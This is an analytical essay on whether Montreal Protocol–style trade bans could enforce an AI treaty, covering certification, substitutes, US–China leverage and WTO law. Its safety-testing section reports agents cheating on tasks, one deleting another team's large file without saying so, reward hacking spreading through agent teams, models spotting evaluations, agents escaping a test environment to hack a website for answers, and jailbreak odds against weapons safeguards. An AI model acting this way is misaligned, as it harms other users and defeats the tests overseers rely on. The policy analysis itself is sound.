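Supporters of a broader ban can reply that officials don't need to inspect the pump if they can inspect the country that made it. The certification plan by Trager and others takes this approach. Customs officers already record where goods were made, and inspectors could concentrate on a country's laws, data centres and chip purchases.

The ozone treaty provides a small precedent for governments submitting data in return for trade. In 1993, twelve non-parties, and eleven countries and territories that had joined the Protocol but not its London Amendment, sent in data to seek exemption from the trade bans, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993). The parties exempted only four of them. However, reporting how many tonnes of CFCs a country uses is much simpler than proving that nobody there is training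 a banned model.

Certifying countries would also be an imprecise way to screen goods like the pump. It would shut out a company in an uncertified country that designed its pumps without AI, but would still let through a design emailed to a certified country. If the ban covered all goods from uncertified countries, it would amount to a general embargo, which would be so expensive for members that holdouts might not believe they would impose it.

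Members could certify individual firms instead. A firm would need a certificate to sell to them, and would have to open its records to auditors to get one. This would give exporters a reason to cooperate, which partly answers the panel's objection that inspections depend on their cooperation.

In 1989 the US Congress passed a tax on imported goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, including electronics that no longer contained any. According to The Tax Adviser, a journal for American accountants, importers could calculate the tax using a letter from the manufacturer giving the weight of each chemical used. If the importer could not determine the weight, an official table supplied a standard figure for the product. For products missing from the table, the tax was 1 per cent of the customs value.

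The government could therefore tax these goods without finding any trace of CFCs in them. But it came to doubt manufacturers' letters saying they had used none, and began to challenge those letters with laboratory tests, as The Tax Adviser also reports. When a test found the chemicals above a set level, officials used the table to work out the tax.

An AI clause could copy the letters and the standard charges, but not the tests. Officials would have no independent way to show that a pump maker's letter was false, unless an employee or a leaked document revealed it. A standard charge is also easier to justify for a tax than for a ban, because an honest importer who can't prove its case might lose 1 per cent of a product's value under a tax but would lose the whole sale under a ban.

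Certification looks much more practical for companies that train frontier models or rent out large numbers of chips. There are few of them, and auditors can visit their data centres, count their chips and compare their electricity bills with the work they report. Members could limit their purchases of AI services to certified developers. However, a certificate that a developer had obeyed the training limits would not show that its models were safe.

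This would still leave members' pump makers exposed to rivals that used banned models. The ozone treaty's parties accepted a similar gap in 1993, when they stopped trying to keep out foreign electronics that factories might have cleaned with CFCs. They knew the gap would soon close, because CFC production was ending and nearly all the exporting countries had joined. Members of an AI treaty could not count on production of the banned models ending or on nearly all exporting countries joining.

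## Is there a safer substitute for what would be banned?

CFC production could end because companies had found other ways to cool food, make foam and clean electronics. An AI ban would be easier to accept if users of the banned models could switch to something safer that did nearly the same job.

### How substitutes cut the cost of joining

DuPont announced in October 1986 that substitutes were possible within five years, but many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, according to DeSombre. CFCs were, however, a small part of the cost of most things that used them. The OECD puts American CFC sales at about $500 million a year and the goods and services involving CFCs at $28 billion. If buyers had paid five times as much for the same quantity, the extra $2 billion would have been about 7 per cent of the $28 billion.

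Many companies avoided even this cost by finding methods that needed no fluorocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs and their closest replacements. In 1989 DuPont forecast that such methods would replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000. Four years later it raised that forecast to 49 per cent and cut its forecast for HCFCs, the milder chemical substitutes, from 30 to 11 per cent.

Some of the new methods saved money. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by changing how it made electronic goods so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. Switching American spray cans to hydrocarbon propellants saved consumers an estimated $165 million a year. Because each treaty limit covered a whole group of chemicals, a country could start with whichever one was easiest to replace.

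Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-country example shows why substitutes mattered for membership. When joining costs 5, a country gains by joining only if at least seven others have joined. If substitutes cut the cost to 3, six others are enough. The trade ban can also be milder, since losing half as much trade would be enough to keep the last country from leaving.

### Did the substitutes or the treaty come first?

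There is no agreed substitute for the AI that would be banned. If the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were already available, it offers little encouragement for AI. The lack of an AI substitute today matters less if companies developed the chemical substitutes because of the treaty.

DeSombre argues that the treaty led companies to develop CFC substitutes. DuPont introduced new aerosol propellants in the 1970s under consumer pressure, but stopped looking for other CFC substitutes at the start of the 1980s. It resumed only in 1986, after the Vienna Convention had been signed and while countries were negotiating binding limits. That year the American industry's lobby concluded that fully satisfactory fluorocarbon alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future, and DeSombre finds no sign that companies were secretly working on them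 at the time. Yet by 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging.

The change makes commercial sense. A chemical that costs several times as much as a CFC is worth developing only if customers will have to buy it, and international limits would force far more customers to do so than American rules alone.

DeSombre thinks other scholars, including James Sebenius, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, assume in their explanations of the treaty that substitutes were already available. That assumption mostly doesn't fit the dates. But DuPont's announcement came eleven months before governments agreed the Protocol, so negotiators knew that a major producer thought substitutes could be developed and roughly how long that would take. Governments also waited until 1990, when some substitutes were on sale, to agree to end CFC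 production altogether.

Companies seem to have developed the first substitutes because they expected limits on CFCs, and those substitutes then made stricter limits affordable. National taxes on CFCs also helped, and some commentators give them more credit than the treaty. DeSombre replies that governments probably would not have imposed those taxes without the treaty.

Governments might therefore sign an AI treaty before a safer substitute existed, if developers could credibly promise one. Governments would also need to be able to tell whether a proposed substitute was safer and worked. This was simple for CFCs, because a chemist could measure how much ozone a new gas would destroy, and a refrigerator maker could see whether it cooled.

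### What could replace a frontier model?

For many jobs, a smaller or narrower model would do. A bank that screens payments for fraud does not need a system that can also write software and plan experiments. The bank would give up flexibility, and could test the narrow model on past cases to see how much this mattered. Companies that use AI agents for long and varied work would lose far more, because no collection of narrow models does the same job.

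Narrow models are not always safe, though. A model trained only to design proteins might help somebody design a toxin, so a regulator would have to look at what a model was trained to do as well as its size.

A model trained under a compute cap could still be general-purpose, but its users would give up whatever only larger training runs can provide. They could lose a great deal under a cap as low as the one in the treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded that cap in 2024. A buyer couldn't tell from a model's answers whether its developer had kept to the cap, but inspectors with access to the chips and training records could.

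A cap's weakness is that it limits the computation used in training, not the danger of the resulting model. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, models trained under the same cap become more capable. Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of safety researchers, criticises evaluations that run models with only a fraction of the computing power they get in real use. Such an evaluation could make a capped model look weaker than it is in practice.

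The substitute that would require the least change from users is a frontier model that has passed agreed safety tests. Users would keep nearly all of a frontier model's abilities but would have some requests refused. This would be the closest equivalent to a new refrigerant that works in existing refrigerators, but only if the tests could show which models were safe.

### What safety tests can show

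Tests can already show large differences in how models behave. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

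The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
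| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer could use these figures to choose a model, and a regulator could set a maximum rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train a model to pass them. Differences between models from the same company suggest that regulators would have to certify each model separately.

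But the count depends on detecting the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. It instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, though this works only for the planted loopholes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and described the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates, because the monitor may miss some cases.

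A good score may also not carry over to other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A regulator that tested agents one at a time could therefore certify a model that behaved badly in a team.

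A model's cheating rate depends on both the model and the test. Chemicals are very different in this respect, because an HCFC does at most 11 per cent as much damage to ozone as the same weight of CFC-11, whichever refrigerator it leaks from.

Catastrophic behaviour is harder to test for than cheating, because evaluators can't wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. They have to infer the risk from what a model can do and how it seems inclined to behave, and both are uncertain. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

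In August Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

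METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later review based on much more access, is similarly mixed about a different danger, that AI might automate research and development. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The developers admit that their tests have limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the shortcomings of each of the company's three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Unlike a refrigerant, a model that recognises a test might behave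 well only while the test lasts.

Agreed tests could therefore keep the worst-behaved models off members' markets, which would be worth doing, but they could not yet justify certifying a frontier model as safe.

### When the danger comes from the ability

Chemists could largely separate what made CFCs harmful from what made them useful. A refrigerator needs a gas that evaporates and condenses at suitable temperatures, and HFCs do this without the chlorine that damages ozone. The separation was imperfect because CFCs' stability was both useful and harmful.

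In a frontier model, the useful ability is often also the dangerous one. For example, the skill a company would pay for to find holes in its own network is the one a criminal would use to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find their own way into a realistic company network with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such work.

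Astra was also the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. A model with a low cheating rate can evidently still have dangerous abilities.

Cheating can become more dangerous as models improve, even if its rate stays the same. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation; weaker agents that tried to cheat in the same way would only have failed the test.

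This also makes METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models less useful for a treaty. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, it stops being safe as its developer improves it, and developers have a reason to improve it because customers pay for more capable models.

The best reply is that AI models have many separate capabilities, and most users could do without the most dangerous ones. Hardly any customers need help growing a pathogen. A developer can leave such material out of the training data or block requests for it, and the model will still write software and answer tax questions. In a reply to a critic that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's strong biological safeguards among measures that were very costly commercially. A treaty that required these safeguards of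 every developer would reduce that cost, since customers could not switch to a less careful competitor.

The Montreal Protocol allowed HCFCs as imperfect substitutes for CFCs because they were much less harmful, then scheduled them for phase-out too. An AI treaty could similarly begin by allowing models that lack the most dangerous knowledge, then tighten its standards as developers learn to meet them.

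Blocking requests is a weak form of separation because the model still has the ability. In Gray Swan's tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, each attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards had a 1.4 per cent chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Leaving the knowledge out of training should be more robust, particularly for open-weight models, which users can alter. The Seoul workshop's account mentions work on tamper-resistant safeguards of this kind.

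The reply is persuasive for biological weapons, but much less so for programming, long-term planning and AI research. Those skills would help a model escape its developers' control, but nearly every large customer wants them, so developers can't filter them out and still sell the same product. A safer substitute would have to be equally capable and reliably well behaved. Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can make progress towards this, but nobody can yet show that a model meets that standard.

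Partial substitutes could still make joining easier for most countries, which want AI mainly for medicine, administration and business. They would do less for a government that wants the most capable models in order to stay ahead of its rivals, a purpose for which no country needed CFCs. A weaker model wouldn't keep that government ahead, so it would probably accept one only if its rivals had to do the same.

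## Could members impose such a ban on the United States or China?

The ozone bans put less pressure on large economies that could supply themselves than on countries that needed members' markets or supplies. The United States and China are both such economies, and their participation matters more to an AI treaty than any other country's.

The United States and China are both large exporters. China exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025, nearly twice as much as the United States, according to index.vn, a website that uses World Trade Organization (WTO) data. In 2024 China had 14.6 per cent of world goods exports and the United States had 8.4 per cent. Those exports equalled about a fifth of China's economy but about 7 per cent of America's. An AI clause would put only a small part of this trade at risk, because it would cover chips, AI services and perhaps a few other products.

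A country that loses one market can often find another. China's exports to the United States fell by about 20 per cent in 2025, but its gains elsewhere were almost three times as large as the loss, according to Index1520's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that trade between the two countries fell by around 30 per cent and that American buyers replaced about two-thirds of the gap with imports from other countries. A treaty ban would be harder to escape, because all the members would close their markets together. But each member would lose one of its largest trading partners, and some would be tempted to keep trading.

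### The United States as the holdout

In theory, members could badly damage the American AI industry, because it depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Korean memory. American factories could not replace these quickly. No group of countries had comparable power over American CFC producers in 1987.

But the suppliers would also hurt themselves. South Korea sells most of its high-bandwidth memory to American companies and would lose those sales. South Korea and Taiwan both rely on American military support, and ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California. The United States could retaliate by withholding weapons, parts or chip designs, or by cutting members off from American models and data centres. It would have good reason to doubt that members would carry out a threat that would do them so much harm.

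Members could instead refuse to buy American AI services, much as the ozone treaty's parties refused refrigerators from non-parties. This would cost American developers revenue, but members would need another supplier. The main alternative is China, so the threat would be much more plausible if China had joined.

In 1992, Barrett recounts, the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other rich countries, including the United States, adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. When the United States later stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move there, and they insisted on easier terms before ratifying. A large country that stays out of a treaty can therefore weaken it even for the countries that join.

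### China as the holdout

If the United States joined and China did not, members would control most of the world's advanced chips. But the United States already restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them, and in November 2026 it restricted renting the chips too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, says the new rule is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

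The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Renting computing power to these companies had generally been legal until then.

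A threat to withhold chips would add little pressure on China, which already has trouble getting them. Members could instead offer to lift the restrictions if China accepted limits on its developers, so the clause would work mainly as a reward. That reward might not be very attractive, since Beijing was limiting purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. Members would also be supplying a rival with chips, so they would want inspections in place first.

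A broader ban on Chinese goods would put more pressure on Beijing but be very expensive for members. McKinsey calls China a "factory to the factories" because it supplies so many of the parts and machines that manufacturers elsewhere use. Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and this applies especially well to a country that so many manufacturers depend on.

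### Retaliation over chips and minerals

China can also withhold materials that members need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

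Beijing has used this power several times since 2024, though it has since suspended most of the measures.

| Date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | After the United States widens its chip controls, China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it | China suspends the ban in November 2025 |
| April 2025 | China requires export licences for seven rare earths | Still in force |
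| October 2025 | China adds five more rare earths and covers foreign products made with Chinese ones | China suspends these controls in November 2025 |
| 9 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of the October controls | Suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| 19 November 2026 | The American rule on rented chips takes effect | China threatens countermeasures |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban | Suspension runs to 27 January 2027 |

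The suspensions of November 2025 followed a summit in South Korea between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Straits Times says China's controls had helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

A year later, Washington was less cautious. It issued the rule on rented chips only days after both governments formally extended their truce on 9 November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings. Ferreira (2026), in *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental*, reported China's threat of countermeasures on 18 November, a day before the two presidents were due to meet. Yet six days later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban until January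 2027, when it could have let the suspension lapse (Open Magazine, 2026, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*).

China's restraint may not last. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further. But Xi has a domestic reason to want calm, because the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027.

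Over these two years, the United States and China each hurt the other enough to win concessions, but neither made the other give up its AI ambitions. This is weak evidence about a treaty, because neither was asking the other to accept safety limits. It does show that a ban on China would harm members in ways beyond lost sales. China's October 2025 controls covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, so China could aim similar measures at Dutch or Korean companies if their governments enforced an AI ban.

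### A state that wants AI for its armed forces

Losing export markets hurts a government only if it wants to export. South Korea's electronics industry was worth protecting because foreigners bought its products. But a model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks is valuable to a government even if it never sells the model. Closing members' markets to that government's AI products would not deprive its defence ministry of anything it needed.

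Suppose one country in Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-country example would give up a military advantage worth 6 by joining, which raises its cost of joining from 5 to 11. If the other nine have joined, it gets 8 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it stays out even though it loses all its trade.

Wider membership could also make staying out more attractive. Each new party to the ozone treaty shrank the market open to outsiders, but each rival that limits its AI increases a holdout's military advantage. However, a government building military AI mainly because it fears one rival may lose its reason to continue once inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped.

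Finke assumes, as a pessimistic case, that great powers in an AI agreement would have few material reasons to obey it and would obey mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, and Finke is unsure that they would. If AI allowed a country to make nearly everything it needed, excluding it from world trade would be a much weaker punishment.

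The objection is weaker against a ban on selling chips, because a military programme needs chips as much as a commercial one. Losing foreign customers might also slow a military programme, since private companies currently pay for most of the data centres used to train frontier models. But the United States and China both have large home markets and governments that could pay for such a programme. China's own chips, though scarce, might be enough for one. Trade pressure alone is therefore unlikely to stop either country if its leaders believe AI will decide the balance of power.

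### A ban that has not brought the United States in

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste and bars its members from sending such waste to non-parties or accepting it from them. By August 2024 it had 190 member countries, plus the European Commission, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste*. The United States signed the convention in 1990 and the Senate approved it in 1992, but the country has never become a party.

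The penalty is mild because Article 11 of the convention lets members make separate agreements with non-parties. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that these agreements must protect the environment at least as well as the convention does. The United States has several:

- An OECD agreement among 37 countries covers waste sent for recycling and other forms of recovery.
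- An agreement with Canada, dating from 1986, covers shipments in both directions for recycling or disposal.
- Mexico can send waste to the United States for recycling or disposal, but can receive American waste only for recycling.
- Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines can send waste to the United States but can't receive any from it.

American companies can therefore still trade waste with most rich countries and with their nearest neighbours, but they cannot send it to most developing countries, which the convention's negotiators particularly wanted to protect. The ban partly achieves its purpose even though it has not led the United States to join.

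Members have also found ways to keep trading with the United States when the rules became stricter. The convention has covered most plastic waste since January 2021. EPA's *New International Requirements for the Export and Import of Plastic Recyclables* describes an arrangement that the United States and Canada made in October 2020. It allows non-hazardous plastic waste to cross their border without consent for each shipment, as long as the receiving country manages it properly. Campaigners said the arrangement would break the convention, according to BAN's *Greens say U.S.-Canada plastic shipping violates treaty*. Canada, a party to the convention, evidently cared more about keeping this trade than avoiding that criticism.

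By staying out, the United States has missed the chance to participate fully in decisions on electronic waste and liability, and American firms abroad have trouble sending waste home, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*. These disadvantages have not persuaded Congress to pass the law that the EPA says the president needs before ratifying.

The United States may not have stayed out of the Basel Convention deliberately. Yang and Fulton (2016), in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, argue that the main obstacle has been doubt about whether existing American law gives the government enough power to carry out the treaty, and that politics has mattered less. If so, the convention is poor evidence that the United States would defy a severe penalty. But a more damaging ban would have given Congress a stronger reason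 to settle the legal question.

The two treaties also handle exceptions differently. Parties to the ozone treaty had to approve each exemption together, while Basel members make their own agreements. De Anzizu considers it a weakness that the Basel secretariat has no role in checking compliance. If an AI treaty allowed separate agreements, the countries most dependent on American chips and models would probably be the first to ask the United States for one.

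### Seven months against several years

The Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs from non-parties took effect more than two years after governments adopted the treaty, and its ban on exporting CFCs to them took effect after more than five. The delay gave governments time to join, and it did little harm because ozone loss built up over decades.

A ban on AI chips would have much less time to work than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans had. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes at least 12 months to build on current plans, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four months. If the United States limited its developers and China refused to limit its own, China might catch up before a ban on new chips had much effect. The chips China already had would keep working, and a ban announced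 in advance would give its companies time to stockpile more.

Delay would be an even bigger problem if the United States were the holdout. It would start with the lead and most of the world's AI computing power, so it could move further ahead while members waited for the ban to hurt.

Cutting off remote access would be much faster. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Members could end that access almost immediately, but they could not do the same to the United States because so many of the data centres are there.

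A single government can also act quickly once it has decided what to do. The American rule on rented chips took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. Dozens of countries would take far longer to agree on a similar rule, so a treaty would need to have its trade measures ready when it entered into force.

If trade pressure failed, members could leave the treaty under the four-month notice clause that Finke recommends. Without that clause, they might still argue that a non-party's chance of overtaking them was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty under international law. Finke thinks this is one of the more likely situations for that argument to apply.

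### What WTO rules would allow

The United States and China both belong to the WTO, so either could complain that the ban broke WTO rules. On its face, a ban on AI chips would conflict with three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods.

| GATT article | What it requires | Why the ban would conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any advantage given to one country's goods must go to like goods from every WTO member | Members would admit a party's chips but not identical chips from a non-party |
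| XI | Governments may tax imports and exports but, with some exceptions, not ban them | The clause would ban trade outright |
| XIII | Import and export restrictions must treat all countries alike | The ban would apply only to non-parties |

Members could defend the ban under Article XX, which allows measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. They would have to show that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. The ban also could not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions or be disguised protectionism.

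The OECD thought several features of the ozone bans helped to justify them under this article. The bans followed international scientific assessments and were part of a wider set of policies. They also exempted non-parties that met the treaty's limits, so a country's treatment did not depend only on whether it had joined. Parties could also have relied on a separate exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which an AI treaty could not easily use.

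The AI drafts would be harder to defend. Governments agree less about the danger of AI than they did about that of CFCs, and neither draft treaty from 2025 exempts a non-party that follows the rules. De Anzizu advises that measures against non-parties should mirror those that members apply to one another, but the drafts treat sales to parties and non-parties differently.

Article XXI, the security exception, looks like a better fit. It lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as when the traded goods supply a military or during an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that governments have wide discretion but that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that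 its steel and aluminium tariffs met that test.

The United States has long argued that each government should judge its own security needs, so challenging other countries for doing so would be awkward. China would be more likely to bring a case, since it complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. Article XXI also protects actions governments take to meet their United Nations duties on peace and security, but the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution that would create such a duty.

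Remote access would fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services. That agreement requires equal treatment for service suppliers from all WTO members, so a ban on buying AI services from a non-party would need an exception. It also limits restrictions on foreign suppliers in sectors that a government has promised to open, which for many governments include computer services. Refusing to rent chips to a non-party's customers would probably be easier to defend, because the agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign buyers. The agreement's exceptions for health and security are similar to those for goods.

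No country formally challenged the ozone bans, even in the early years when there were more non-parties. The OECD attributes this mainly to politics, since few governments would want to attack a treaty that so many others had signed. The few countries still outside by 1997 had little at stake, and any that met the limits could seek an exemption instead of bringing a case. China could not have brought a WTO complaint while it was outside the Protocol, because it did not join the WTO until 2001. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, every party had ratified the first four amendments by 2014, so the bans hardly mattered again until the Kigali Amendment.

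No country challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, so no panel ever ruled on whether they were legal. The lack of a challenge is also little evidence that an AI ban on the United States or China would go unchallenged, because either country would have the motive and the lawyers to fight it.

Even so, law would probably be a smaller obstacle than retaliation. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing, unless the two sides have agreed on another way to hear appeals. A government that wins can get permission to retaliate, but Washington and Beijing have both shown they will retaliate without it. The legal risk matters more for smaller members, whose governments might use it as a reason not to enforce the ban.

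### Starting with middle-sized states

Members could first apply the ban only to countries other than the United States and China. Most of these countries import their advanced chips and could not soon make their own. They are in much the same position as the small CFC importers that hurried to join the Montreal Protocol in 1993.

The United States already puts pressure on some of them. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many sales to American-owned companies there. The stated reason is that buyers might pass the chips on to other countries. This is an ordinary export control, but a treaty could use the same power to give these countries easier access if they accepted limits and inspections.

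Such a clause would make it harder for a great power outside the treaty to use other countries' data centres. It would also reduce smuggling if new members had to track their chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that enough Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. The clause could also stop developers from moving to a middle-sized country to escape limits at home.

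The United States would almost certainly have to be a member, because its companies design most of the chips. Without it, European and Asian members could withhold chipmaking machines and access to their markets, but that would matter less to a country that mainly wants to buy or rent Nvidia processors. If China stayed outside, it could supply other non-members with open-weight models.

A clause limited to these countries would not answer the unilateral-handicap objection. Brazil's membership would do little to reassure an American government worried about China, or a Chinese government worried about the United States.

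A ban that exempted the great powers would also be hard to justify to the countries it targeted, and some might retaliate. Brazil could lose access to chips for refusing limits that China refused without any new penalty, even though China is much closer to building the systems that members fear. The exemption would also weaken the legal case for the ban, because a WTO panel could see it as the kind of arbitrary discrimination that Article XX forbids.

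The United States, the European Community and Japan had joined the Montreal Protocol before its trade bans began, so smaller countries faced a penalty for refusing limits that the largest users of ozone-depleting chemicals had already accepted. If the United States and China first agreed on AI limits for themselves, a ban could put similar pressure on other countries. If they did not, it would mainly affect where the two countries could rent data centres.
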